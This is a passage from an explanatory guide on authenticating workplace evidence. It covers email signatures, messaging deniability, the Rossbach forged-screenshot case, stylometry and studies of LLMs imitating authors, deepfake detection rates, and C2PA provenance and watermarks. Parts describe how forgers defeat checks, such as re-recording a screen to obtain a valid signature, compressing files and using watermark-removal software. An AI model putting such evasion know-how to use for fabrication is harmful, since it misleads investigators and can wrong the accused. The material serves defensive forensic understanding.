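5. An examiner who has the complete email file can repeat the check later, provided the public key is still available.

A valid signature is strong evidence that the domain's server sent this text. A printout or screenshot doesn't include the signature, so the investigator needs the original file. Domains also replace their keys from time to time, and an old signature is hard to check once the public key is gone.

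A failed signature check is weaker evidence of forgery than it may seem, because mailing lists and security filters often add a footer to an email, which changes the body and breaks a genuine signature. Email between employees of the same company may have no signature, because it never leaves the company's system.

A valid signature also does not prove who wrote the email. The signature belongs to the domain, and the domain's owner has to prevent one user from sending mail in another's name. A forger can also register a domain one letter different from the company's and validly sign mail from it. In the Pikesville case, a valid signature could have shown that Gmail's servers sent the email with the cloned recording, but police still had to find out who was behind the account. DKIM would not have exposed the forgery at Addison Lee either, because Kelly altered the old text before forwarding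 it, and a signature on the forwarded email would have covered the altered version.

### Why encrypted messages may not prove authorship

Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which means that only the phones or computers in a conversation can read the messages. The designers deliberately avoided making these systems provide strong proof of who wrote what.

Suppose Reyes sends Keller a message on Signal. Their phones share a secret key, which his phone uses to compute a short code from the message. Keller's phone computes the code again and checks that the two match. Only their phones have the key, and Keller knows hers did not write the message, so she can be sure it came from his. But she cannot prove this to her employer, because her phone could have produced a matching code for any text she chose. A DKIM signature does not have this problem, because the recipient can check it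 but cannot create one. Signal also discards each message's key soon after using it, so a saved conversation has no codes left to check.

Cryptographers call this property deniability. It makes an online conversation more like a spoken one, in which both people know what they said but neither has a signed transcript. It protects people whose private messages leak, but it also helps harassers who deny writing theirs.

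Deniability removes only the mathematical proof, and the phones may still hold plenty of other evidence. Anglano, Canonico and Guazzone (2016), in *Forensic Analysis of the ChatSecure Instant Messaging Application on Android Smartphones*, examined an app that encrypted messages in transit and kept copies of messages and files in two encrypted databases on the phone. The researchers could decrypt the databases with the user's passphrase, which they could recover from the phone's memory while the app was running. They could then reconstruct who had written to whom and when. This is possible with a phone in a laboratory. But if an employer has a screenshot of a Signal chat, both phones are private and the messages were set to disappear, it may never find out whether the chat was real.

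### How the forgery in Rossbach came to light

In *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center*, the hospital's expert proved that the disputed text messages were fake without accessing either of the relevant phones. Montefiore had fired Andrea Rossbach from the emergency department of its children's hospital in January 2018. She sued in 2019, alleging among other things that her supervisor, Norman Morales, had sexually harassed her.

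In *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center* (2021), the plaintiff testified in October 2020 that she had received the disputed messages in 2017 on an iPhone 5 with a badly cracked screen and a spreading dark stain, or "ink bleed". She said she couldn't take a screenshot, so she photographed the screen with her new iPhone X. Her account gave the expert, Daniel Regard, several details to check. The trial judge, Denise Cote, accepted his findings.

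The image shows no cracks or stain. After Regard pointed this out at a meeting in February 2021, Rossbach changed her account. She said the screen had been flickering and she had steadied it with a finger, but the image shows no finger.

The hospital first received the image as a PDF. When it asked for the original, Rossbach supplied a picture file that lacked the metadata an iPhone X attaches to its photographs. Missing metadata is weak evidence by itself, because many apps remove it when someone sends a picture. But Rossbach had presented this file as the original, and an analysis of its colors indicated that it wasn't a photograph.

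One message included a heart-eyes emoji. Each phone draws emoji in the style of its own operating system, so the emoji's appearance depended on Rossbach's phone, whatever phone Morales used. The design in the image appears only on iPhones running iOS 13 or later, and Rossbach's iPhone 5 could not run anything newer than iOS 10. Apple released iOS 13 in September 2019, almost two years after the messages supposedly arrived.

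**The interface.** The battery symbol, the lettering at the top and several other icons didn't match iOS 10 either. Some features didn't match any version of the iPhone's software. The image showed Morales's first and last names where an iPhone would display only the first, and the empty reply box lacked the usual "iMessage" or "Text Message". Rossbach's expert, Joseph Caruso, answered that a user can change a phone's appearance through its settings or by "jailbreaking" it (removing Apple's restrictions). But he did not testify that either could produce these particular differences, and he had neither examined the phone nor asked Rossbach whether she had altered it.

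The hospital's forensic firm received the iPhone 5 with a handwritten note giving the passcode as 0620. The firm tried the code twice without success, then stopped because ten failed attempts would have disabled the phone permanently. Three weeks later, Rossbach gave the same passcode under oath. She had already traded in the iPhone X during the lawsuit without keeping a copy of its data. Cote concluded that she had deliberately kept the hospital from examining the evidence.

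Cote dismissed the remaining claims in August 2021, reasoning that no reasonable juror would believe Rossbach after learning of the forgery. Most of the claims about her firing had already failed for other reasons. The harassment claims had been heading for trial, but because of the dismissal, no jury decided whether Morales had harassed her. An employer that discovers a forged message has not necessarily disproved the rest of the complaint.

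Rossbach also asked for a forensic examination of Morales's phones. The hospital had already searched them for relevant data, including all text messages, and Cote saw no reason to go further. The Second Circuit agreed, noting that Rossbach hadn't challenged the integrity of the documents Morales had produced. But an ordinary search like this may miss deleted messages. If Keller's messages pass the other checks, the case for a forensic examination of Reyes's phone is stronger.

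The Second Circuit changed only the penalty for Rossbach's lawyer, Daniel Altaras, and his firm. Cote had made them jointly responsible with Rossbach for the hospital's costs, partly because Altaras kept defending the image after seeing the evidence against it. The penalty required a finding of bad faith, but she had described his conduct as negligent or reckless. The court left her to decide whether he had acted in bad faith.

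*Emoji Version Variations Help Identify Fabricated Evidence*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, concludes from the case that investigators should find out what the sender and the recipient each saw at the time. Opening an old conversation on a new phone can redraw its emoji and make genuine messages look suspicious.

The tests in *Rossbach* are good at catching someone who fabricates an image of a conversation and gets the details wrong. They would not catch Keller if she had renamed a contact and texted herself from a second phone. Her screenshot would have the right emoji, interface and metadata because her phone did display those messages. A screenshot that fails these tests is probably fake, but passing them doesn't prove that it is genuine.

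### What writing style can prove

When technical records don't show who wrote a message, its wording may help. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists saw that he put them in different grammatical positions than she had.

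Software can now systematically compare a disputed text with a person's known writing. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes one method, called LambdaG. It first replaces nouns, verbs and other words that reveal the topic with labels such as NOUN, leaving the small grammatical words and punctuation. It then builds a statistical model of which words, labels and punctuation marks tend to follow which in the person's known writing, and similar models from random samples of other people's sentences. Finally, it calculates how much more probable each item in the disputed text is under the person's model than under the others, and adds up the logarithms of these ratios to score the whole text.

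The score is a rough version of a likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more probable the text is if Reyes wrote it than if someone else did. Raw scores can greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. A score of 4 should mean that the text is 10,000 times more probable if Reyes wrote it, but *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) reports many raw scores between 50 and 100. Examiners therefore have to adjust the scores, usually by testing the method on similar texts whose authors they know.

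Keller's five short messages are probably not enough for such a test. Barlow and colleagues used texts and chats from 46 people, in samples of 100 to 500 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The results were good with at least 200 tokens of both disputed and known writing. With only 100 tokens of known writing, all three adjustments they compared were close to useless or worse. The employer may have thousands of words by Reyes in its email archive, but five abusive texts might total 60 words. Work emails are also a poor match for angry texts, since people write differently in each.

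AI imitation adds another difficulty. Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, samples of real people's emails, text messages and tweets and had it rewrite other texts in their style. Six authorship tests rejected most of the imitations, whether the instructions were simple or elaborate. The results were least certain for emails. Several tests rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine writing by someone else, probably because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than real people, who repeat themselves.

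Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well six newer models could imitate the styles of 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model saw three of a person's reviews and wrote a new one on a different kind of product. The researchers measured how far the new review's style was from that of the real ones, and counted the imitation as successful if the distance fell within the range that suggests a single author. On genuine reviews of about 700 words, the same measure rated a pair by one author as closer than a pair by different authors about 96% of the time.

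| Model | Imitations that passed as the real author |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini did well largely by copying. Under each of two sets of instructions, about 700 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the reviews it had seen, compared with 58 matches between different reviews by the same people. A forger could still use copied sentences, but an investigator who has Reyes's earlier messages can search them for matches. A threat assembled from his old phrases would be suspicious.

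These rates could be too high or too low for a workplace case. Gupta and Ishihara chose reviewers with unusually consistent styles, who turned out to be easier to imitate. But the models are almost a year old, and the instructions were ones an amateur might use. The paper cites a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks fooled authorship tests up to 78% of the time. A match with Reyes's style therefore can't rule out a forgery. A mismatch helps him somewhat, but he could have written in anger or asked an AI to write the threat for him.

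Colleagues' opinions about whether a message sounds like Reyes are even less reliable. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people chat for three minutes with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person. The best imitator was a small, freely available model that the researchers had trained on the person's past messages for less than $5 in computing costs. Participants believed it was the real person in 44% of chats. When they were chatting with the real person, they believed it in only 71%. They knew they might be talking to an AI, and Reyes's colleagues would be similarly alert if he had already told them the messages were fake.

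## How well people and software detect synthetic audio, images and video

Suppose Keller also hands over a voicemail in which Reyes seems to repeat the threat, and a photo that seems to show him beside her car at night. The investigator will probably start by listening to the voicemail and looking at the photo. Several studies published in 2026 measured how well people detect fakes this way.

### How well people do

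Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, participants did slightly worse than chance, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). They performed at chance on images and audio and below chance on video and text, and legal training made no difference.

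Participants were too ready to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine, and too ready to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. An investigator with the same habits would tend to believe a cloned voicemail from Reyes but doubt a real text from him. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately, so their confidence was a poor guide. The test had only 28 items, so a few very convincing fakes or odd-looking genuine clips could have pulled the average below 50%. The exact score therefore matters less than the finding that lawyers and judges did no better than others.

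Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photos like those people submit in everyday disputes, of such things as car damage, spoiled food, deliveries and receipts. An AI model described each photo, and six image generators each made a new picture from the description. The resulting set, SLED-1400, includes the 200 real photos and 1,200 synthetic pictures. The researchers then showed ten real and ten synthetic pictures to each of 136 adults without forensic training, and told them that some were AI-generated.

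Excluding "unsure" answers, people were right 64.8% of the time. They called 35.8% of the real photos synthetic and missed 34.6% of the synthetic ones. On the same pictures, four general-purpose AI models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) never labeled a real photo synthetic, but on average they caught only 44% of the synthetic ones. Three free programs built to detect AI images did far worse. The table shows the share of synthetic pictures caught, by generator.

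| Image generator | People | Average of four AI models | Best specialized detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 14.5% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 11.0% |

People did slightly better than guessing even with the generator whose images were hardest to detect. They called 48.5% of its images synthetic, compared with 35.8% of real photos. A fake was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely as a real photo to be called synthetic, which makes that judgment far too weak a basis for disciplining anyone.

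Real receipts caused the most false alarms, with people calling 51.3% of them synthetic. They cited creases, warping and misaligned text, which are all normal on thermal paper. An employee accused of forging an expense receipt could therefore be wrongly blamed just because the receipt was worn.

An investigator might also paste Keller's photo into a chatbot and ask whether it is real. In this study, a confident answer was less reliable than a hesitant one. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence at 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it rated it at 7. (People were more accurate when they were more confident, unlike in the study by Wang and colleagues.) Asking several chatbots helped little, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All four missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic pictures; if their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about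 10%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but they will also have to detect pictures from newer image generators.

People and AI models tended to make different mistakes, so using both is better than using either alone. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real, but a participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way. Someone who knows the office may notice that the photo shows Reyes's car in a space he never uses. But on 15.2% of the pictures, most people and most of the models were wrong.

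People also struggle to detect synthetic video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed people silent five-second clips of a single person speaking, made with seven recent video generators. Viewers caught 52.6% of the synthetic clips, compared with about 70% to 75% on two earlier collections of deepfakes. They also called 24% of the genuine clips fake, a low enough share to show that they could still tell the two apart to some extent.

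### What a forensic examiner looks for

Forensic examiners test a file rather than rely on whether it looks or sounds right. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods for images into passive ones, which look for anomalies in the picture itself, and active ones, which use a signature or watermark that accompanies it. When a file has no signature or watermark, examiners can use only the passive methods, or similar ones for sound.

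**File structure and compression.** Each phone model and app arranges the data in its files in a particular order. If Keller says that a photo came straight from her phone, the examiner can take test photos with the same model and compare the files. JPEG, a common photo format, divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rounds off the detail in each. Saving the file again repeats the rounding, which can leave a recognizable pattern. If someone pasted Reyes into the scene, his part of the picture may have a different compression history from the rest. But cropping a photo or sending it through a messaging app also rewrites the file, so these traces often show only that the file was changed after the camera made it.

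**Sensor noise.** Some pixels in a camera sensor respond slightly more strongly to light than others. This leaves a faint pattern in the camera's photos that differs from sensor to sensor and stays much the same for years. An examiner can extract the pattern from a few dozen photos taken with Keller's phone and look for it in the disputed one. A match is good evidence that her phone took the photo, and a patch where the pattern is missing may have been inserted. However, the examiner needs the phone, and heavy compression or digital zoom weakens the pattern. A forger can also photograph a synthetic picture on a screen, which gives the new file a genuine sensor pattern.

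**Lighting and geometry.** In a scene lit by a single lamp, a straight line from any point on a shadow through the part of the object that cast it leads back to the lamp. If an examiner draws several such lines on the photo and they don't meet at one point, the shadows don't fit a single lamp. Edges that are parallel in reality, such as those of floor tiles or parking spaces, should also converge on one point in the photo. Compression barely affects these tests, but many photos have no clear shadows or straight lines, and a careful forger can start from a real photo of the right place.

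Recordings made near electrical equipment often contain mains hum, a faint sound from the power supply at about 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency drifts slightly as supply and demand change, in the same way across the whole grid. If someone has logged the grid's frequency, an examiner can match the hum to the log and work out when the recording was made. A sudden jump in the hum suggests a cut. The method usually needs several minutes of sound, so it is little use for a ten-second voicemail. Phone networks also filter out most low frequencies. Playing a cloned voice aloud in an office and recording it again could add genuine hum.

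**Comparison with known recordings.** An examiner can compare the pronunciation, rhythm and vocal resonances in the voicemail with those in recordings that Reyes agrees he made, ideally over a similar phone line and in a similar tone. Software can score the overall similarity. This method works well for detecting an impersonator or a case of mistaken identity, but less well for detecting a clone, which is built to match his voice. A clear mismatch therefore helps Reyes, but a match doesn't show that he spoke the words. Known recordings can also reveal the forger's source material, for example if a phrase in the voicemail is identical to one in a recorded meeting.

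### What a detector's score means

A trained detector is a program that has learned from many labeled examples of genuine and synthetic files. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the program's output separates the two groups as well as possible. Developers don't specify which features to use, so the program may come to rely on the regular patterns that some generators leave when they enlarge a picture, or on the absence of ordinary camera noise. It may also rely on an irrelevant difference, such as the genuine training photos all being larger files.

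A detector gives each file a score, often between 0 and 1, and labels the file synthetic if the score is above a cutoff. The chance that a file is synthetic also depends on the other evidence and on how common forgeries are, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance. A detector can also rank files well by score and still misclassify many of them. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 systems on 100 difficult images, 79 fake and 21 real. TruthScan, a commercial detector, scored a random fake higher than a random real image about 92% of the time. But most of the fakes scored below the standard cutoff of 0.5, so it detected only 35% of them.

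That 92% figure is the AUC, or "area under the curve", for which 50% is no better than chance. Another common measure, the equal error rate, is the error rate at the cutoff where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. Researchers can find that cutoff only because they know which items are synthetic, whereas an employer has to choose a cutoff in advance and will usually get worse results.

A single accuracy figure can mislead even more. One free detector in the same test was right on 81% of the images because it labeled almost everything fake, including 19 of the 21 real photos. An employer should ask a vendor for separate false alarm and miss rates, measured at the cutoff the product uses.

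### How detectors do on recent fakes

Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024, was the standard reference for a while. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that detectors' AUC was roughly 45–50% lower on this collection than on older academic tests for some types of media. No commercial detector in the original Deepfake-Eval-2024 evaluation reached 90% accuracy.

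More recently, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports AUCs of 91.5% for images and 82.2% for video on the same collection, compared with 90% and 79% for the best commercial detectors in 2024. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which makes the detector, but they also published the unfavorable result that it caught only 24% of the fake videos when the cutoff was set to allow 1% false alarms. Fakes have also changed since 2024, so a good score on pictures from that year is weak evidence that a detector will correctly classify one made last month.

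*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents, posted on social media between 2018 and September 2025. The best detectors from universities and government projects reached AUCs of about 75% on images and 74% on video. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but all had trouble, especially with video.

A more recent test suggests that some detectors can identify images from new generators, at least when the whole image is synthetic. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, collected 2,000 pictures that people had made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and shared on X in the week after its release in April 2026. Two free detectors that predated the generator detected 85% and 79% of them, with false alarm rates of 17% and 5.5%. A third detected only 7.5%.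 Its scores separated real from synthetic pictures, but its cutoff for labeling a picture synthetic was far too high for this generator. On a sample of 200 synthetic and 200 real pictures, the commercial detector Hive detected 84% of the synthetic ones with no false alarms, probably because Hive had already trained it on GPT-Image-2.

Ali also combined the four detectors with a check for OpenAI's watermark on that sample. When one positive result from the five was enough to flag a picture, the false alarm rate was 28%. Requiring two positives cut it to 2% and still caught 91.5% of the synthetic pictures. Requiring three produced no false alarms, but the catch rate fell to 69%. For an employer worried about a wrongful finding, a second independent tool is clearly worth having. However, the real photos in this test were uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, before phones processed pictures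 as heavily as they do now, so false alarms could be more common with photos from current phones.

The same product can do well in one test and badly in another. Hive detected 84% of the GPT-Image-2 pictures but only 30% of the fakes in the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, which included face swaps, small edits and heavily compressed images. Most of those images were no more than 256 pixels on their longest side. The best commercial detector in that test, Neural Defend, detected 99% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 3 of the 21 real photos. Reality Defender detected 84% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 2 real photos. With so few real photos, the actual false alarm rates could be much lower or higher.

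New audio detectors are much more accurate than old ones. In *RADAR Challenge 2026*, Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave competing teams more than 100,000 clips in English, Singapore English, Japanese, Vietnamese and two varieties of Mandarin, many of which they had altered with compression, background noise or echo. The best team had an equal error rate of 5.1%, while a widely used older detector had 42.6%, not much better than guessing. The clips from commercial speech services used stock voices, so the results may not apply to a clone of a particular colleague's voice.

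Many free audio detectors are like that older one. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 downloadable systems scored between 48% and 63% accuracy on a current test. It explains that most free detectors learned from a 2019 collection of fakes made with technology from 2018 or earlier. This conclusion helps sell the commercial product that the source promotes, but it fits the results of the RADAR challenge.

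### What makes detection harder

Most evidence reaches an employer after someone has forwarded, cropped or re-recorded it. Each step can remove the traces that detectors use or add misleading new ones.

Compression removes fine detail, which holds many of the traces of synthesis. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of five detectors misclassified 5.3% of 2,000 images, and those images were significantly more compressed than the rest. Screenshots are a particular problem because taking one rescales and recompresses the picture. Miyachi and Uys report that in BitMind's own tests, the AUC for images fell from 93.6% on the originals to 85.5% after JPEG compression and 79.9% after shrinking.

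Some newer communication systems compress speech with a neural codec, which turns the voice into a compact code and uses AI to rebuild the sound at the other end. The rebuilt speech can contain the same kinds of traces as a cloned voice, even when a real person spoke every word. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that detectors performed much worse on speech compressed this way, even if they handled other kinds of distortion well.

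Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again can reduce a detector's accuracy even more. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) tested one widely used detector, of the same design as the older one in the RADAR challenge, on 31 collections of audio. It was over 90% accurate on several standard collections but classified only 8.7% of replayed recordings correctly. A colleague who records Keller's voicemail by holding a phone up to a speaker could therefore make the file much harder to test.

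Short clips and partial edits cause trouble partly because of how detectors sample a file. The audio detector that Zhu and colleagues tested used only the first four seconds of longer recordings, so it would have missed a cloned sentence inserted into the middle of a genuine call. BitMind's video detector normally examines about 16 frames and could miss a brief alteration between them, although a slower setting covers the whole clip. In still images, Deshmukh and colleagues found small AI edits to real photos the hardest fakes to catch, because most of the picture is authentic and pulls the overall score toward "real". An edit that changes only the time on a clock or the name on a badge may therefore be harder to detect than an entirely invented scene.

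Detectors also do worse on fakes from unfamiliar generators. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors trained on a 2019 collection of face swaps. Their AUCs ranged from 76% to 94% on a more recent collection of altered faces, but from 44% to 70% on clips from current video generators. Two of the detectors did much worse on commercial generators than on free ones. Retraining helps, so the date of a detector's last update is as important as its name. BitMind's newer versions raised the AUC from 84% to 90% for images and from 86% to 94% for video on fakes from generators that an earlier version had not been trained on.

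Detection accuracy also varies with language. The detector in *AUDDT* was about 80% accurate on two multilingual collections dominated by English and other European languages, but 26% accurate on a Japanese one. Only two of the speech collections covered a range of accents. If Reyes speaks Tagalog on the voicemail, or English with an accent the detector has rarely processed, a published error rate for American English is weak evidence of how accurate the detector is on that recording.

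### Genuine files that software has enhanced

Phones typically process photos by combining several exposures, removing noise and sharpening edges, and some now use generative AI to fill in detail in zoomed or dark photos. Most of this processing is harmless, but Masud and colleagues, some of whom work for Samsung, give an example in which AI zoom turned an unreadable license plate into a sharp one with the wrong characters. In another example, it slightly changed a person's gaze, mouth and teeth.

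This matters for Keller's photo of a man beside her car at night. She could have taken it honestly and left it unedited, and the phone's software could still have generated the features that make the man look like Reyes. The photo would then be a genuine record of that place and time but unreliable evidence of who the man is, which is the only point in dispute. The investigator should ask for the original file and any unzoomed version, and find out which camera mode Keller used. Masud and colleagues propose that phones store an extra 180 kilobytes with each such photo, which software could use to recover the picture as it was before the AI added detail.

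Enhancement might also cause detectors to flag real photos as fake. *Deepfakes* (2025) reports that unprocessed files from iPhones significantly reduced most detectors' accuracy in a small test. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) examined this on a larger scale, running twelve free detectors on up to 9,115 real smartphone photos. With cutoffs chosen to suit modern AI images, the detectors wrongly flagged between 17% and 91% of the photos. One detector flagged 0.2% with a cutoff based on older fakes and 39% with the modern cutoff.

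The phones' processing was probably not the main cause of the false alarms. Most of the detectors did not give more false alarms on photos from phones with heavier processing, and four gave fewer. Von Stryk and Keuper consider outdated training and poorly chosen cutoffs more important. However, almost none of the photos came from phones released since 2021, so the effect of the latest cameras is unknown.

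The detector in *AUDDT* labeled 82% of real speech recordings as fake after AI software had cleaned them up. Video call programs often remove background noise automatically, and a well-meaning employee may run a muffled recording through a cleaning tool before handing it in. A detector can then correctly identify AI processing in a recording where every word is genuine. Its score can't show the employer whether the processing changed anything that matters to its decision.

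### What an examiner's report should state

An employer that pays for an examination should get more than a percentage. A competent report should state:

- what the examiner received, its hash, how it arrived, and whether it is the original or a copy;
- which methods and software versions the examiner used, and what cutoff they chose before running each test;
- how often each method produces false alarms and misses on similar material, with comparable length, compression and language, including fakes from recent generators;
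- every result, including those that point the other way;
- how much more probable the results are if the file is synthetic than if it is genuine, and whether ordinary processing could explain them.

The examiner may answer "inconclusive", and for a compressed ten-second voicemail that will often be the honest answer. The examiner should not say whether Reyes is guilty, which depends on other evidence, or assume that Keller made the file if it is fake. The audio analysis in the Pikesville case, for example, could not show who had made the recording.

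## Provenance records: signed files, watermarks and what they prove

A provenance record is information that a camera, editing program or AI generator is designed to attach to a file when making or changing it, whereas a forensic examiner looks for traces left by accident. A surviving record can settle questions that a detector's score can't, but most of the items that reach a personnel department have lost theirs or never had one.

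### How a file gets a signed record

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Its signed records are called Content Credentials, and an explainer from C2PA describes how they work:

1. A device or program records what it did. A phone might record that it took a photo at a certain time, an editing program that it cropped the photo, and an AI generator that it created the picture. C2PA calls these statements assertions.
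2. The program computes a hash of the picture, sound or video.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key, as a mail server does for DKIM.
4. It stores the signed record in the file. Some programs also add an invisible watermark or keep a fingerprint of the content, so that a reader can find a copy of the record online if the file loses it.
5. Later, a reader's program computes the hash again, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

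C2PA (2025) also keeps a list of trusted time-stamping services. According to its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a trusted time stamp lets a reader check an old signature indefinitely. This matters because a workplace dispute may reach a court years after someone took the photo.

A valid signature shows that a listed signer signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signer is normally the company behind the camera or program, not the person who used it. The core standard doesn't cover personal identity, although extensions to it do. A signed photo from Keller's phone would show what kind of device took it, but not who was holding the device.

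An examiner should also read the record closely, because the signer may not vouch for everything in it. C2PA attributes "created" assertions to the signer, but not "gathered" ones. The history can also omit edits. If Keller crops a photo in a program that doesn't support the standard and then opens it in one that does, the second program can sign the cropped version without listing the crop. Under C2PA, the new signer implicitly accepts the change.

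C2PA states that provenance information alone can't show whether content is true. A signed video of Reyes shouting could come from a rehearsal for an office play.

### One recording on its way to a personnel file

Suppose Keller films Reyes threatening her in a corridor, and her phone's camera app signs the video. The file on her phone has a complete provenance record. If the investigator copied it at this point, without letting any app convert it, an examiner could confirm that nobody had altered it since the phone signed it.

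Keller instead trims the clip to the ten seconds that matter, using an editing program that supports the standard. The program signs a new record, which lists the trim and includes the original video's record as an "ingredient". It checks the original's signature at that moment and records the result. But the trimmed file doesn't contain the footage Keller cut, so nobody can repeat that check without the original. If she cut out her own remark that provoked Reyes, the record would show that she trimmed the video but not what she removed.

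She then sends the clip to her manager through a chat app. Many chat apps compress video and discard the attached data, so the manager's copy probably has no record. Even if the record survived, the hash would no longer match the compressed video. The manager forwards the copy to the personnel department, which saves it in Reyes's file. If the department's software signs documents as they arrive, the video will again have a valid signature, but it will cover nothing that happened before the video arrived.

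The missing record is no reason to suspect Keller, since ordinary forwarding explains it. Forwarding can also make a hash check fail, so a failed check is weak evidence. The investigator should look for the original on Keller's phone. If she has deleted it, a watermark or fingerprint might still lead to a stored copy of the record, provided her phone or editing program created one.

### Valid signatures on false recordings

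The easiest way to get a genuine signature on a fake is to play the fake on a screen or through a loudspeaker and record it with a phone that signs its files. The signature correctly shows that the phone captured those sights or sounds at that time. Re-recording can also add a genuine sensor pattern or mains hum. Some Sony cameras store depth measurements that can expose a flat screen, but there is no equivalent for a voice from a loudspeaker. An investigator can ask for the recording from the minutes before and after the disputed words, and ask who else was in the room.

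Someone who steals a private key can sign anything with it. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, define such an attacker as having less than $50,000 to spend, which is an assumption rather than a measured price. They left stolen keys out of their tests because no purely cryptographic check can catch them. Someone has to discover the theft and revoke the certificate, the document that ties the key to its owner. Trusted time stamps then help separate files signed before the theft from those signed later.

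A forger may not need the signing key. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode to make the camera sign an image it hadn't taken. Revoking certificates also casts doubt on genuine photos from the same cameras.

C2PA's current signatures do not include any designed to withstand quantum computers. It plans to add one, ML-DSA, when common cryptographic software supports it.

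In an office dispute, someone is much less likely to steal a manufacturer's signing key than to film a screen, since anyone can point a phone at a laptop.

### How watermarks in AI output work

A watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself that people can't notice but a matching detector can. Google's SynthID is the best-known example. For pictures, one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels, and a second network learns to recognize them. The developers train the two together on cropped, compressed and recolored pictures so that the pattern survives such changes. SynthID also hides a similar pattern in audio.

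SynthID watermarks text by changing how a language model chooses words. The model usually has several suitable candidates for the next word. SynthID uses a secret key to score each candidate and slightly favors those with high scores. The text still reads normally, but its average score is higher than chance would produce, and a detector with the key can measure the difference.

Karen Massin, Google's head of government affairs for the EU institutions, calls the company's SynthID watermark "industry-leading" (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). This is a company's praise for its own product and doesn't measure how often SynthID makes errors. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva measured detection rates for three other watermarks and for signed C2PA records, with each detector set to allow one false alarm in 1,000 genuine files.

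| Method | Untouched files | Compressed and cropped, or re-encoded | Remade with another AI model | After removal software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed C2PA record | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian Shading watermark | 99.3% | 86.2% | 67.1% | 24.3% |
| Tree Ring watermark | 97.3% | 71.8% | 52.3% | 8.9% |
| Stable Signature watermark | 97.8% | 64.3% | 38.9% | 12.7% |

These figures are a rough guide at best. The paper lists Sora and Veo 2 as publicly available models, but their developers haven't released either for download. But the general pattern is believable. Signed records fail after any change because the hash no longer matches, while watermarks survive ordinary handling fairly well but do badly against deliberate removal. SynthID could do better or worse than these three.

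A detected watermark is strong evidence even if the detection rate is mediocre, because false alarms are rare. After compression, the detector for Gaussian Shading flags 86.2% of watermarked files and 0.1% of genuine ones, so a positive result is about 860 times as likely if the file came from that generator than if it is genuine.

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, mainly because the forger may have used a generator that adds no watermark. Suppose half of all forgers use one that does. The detector would then find no watermark in about 57% of compressed fakes (1 − 0.5 × 0.862), compared with 99.9% of genuine files. An investigator who initially put the chance of a fake at 50% should lower it to about 36%. If the forgers also used removal software, the chance would fall only to about 47%. The one-half figure is invented, and a lower share would make a negative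 result even weaker evidence.

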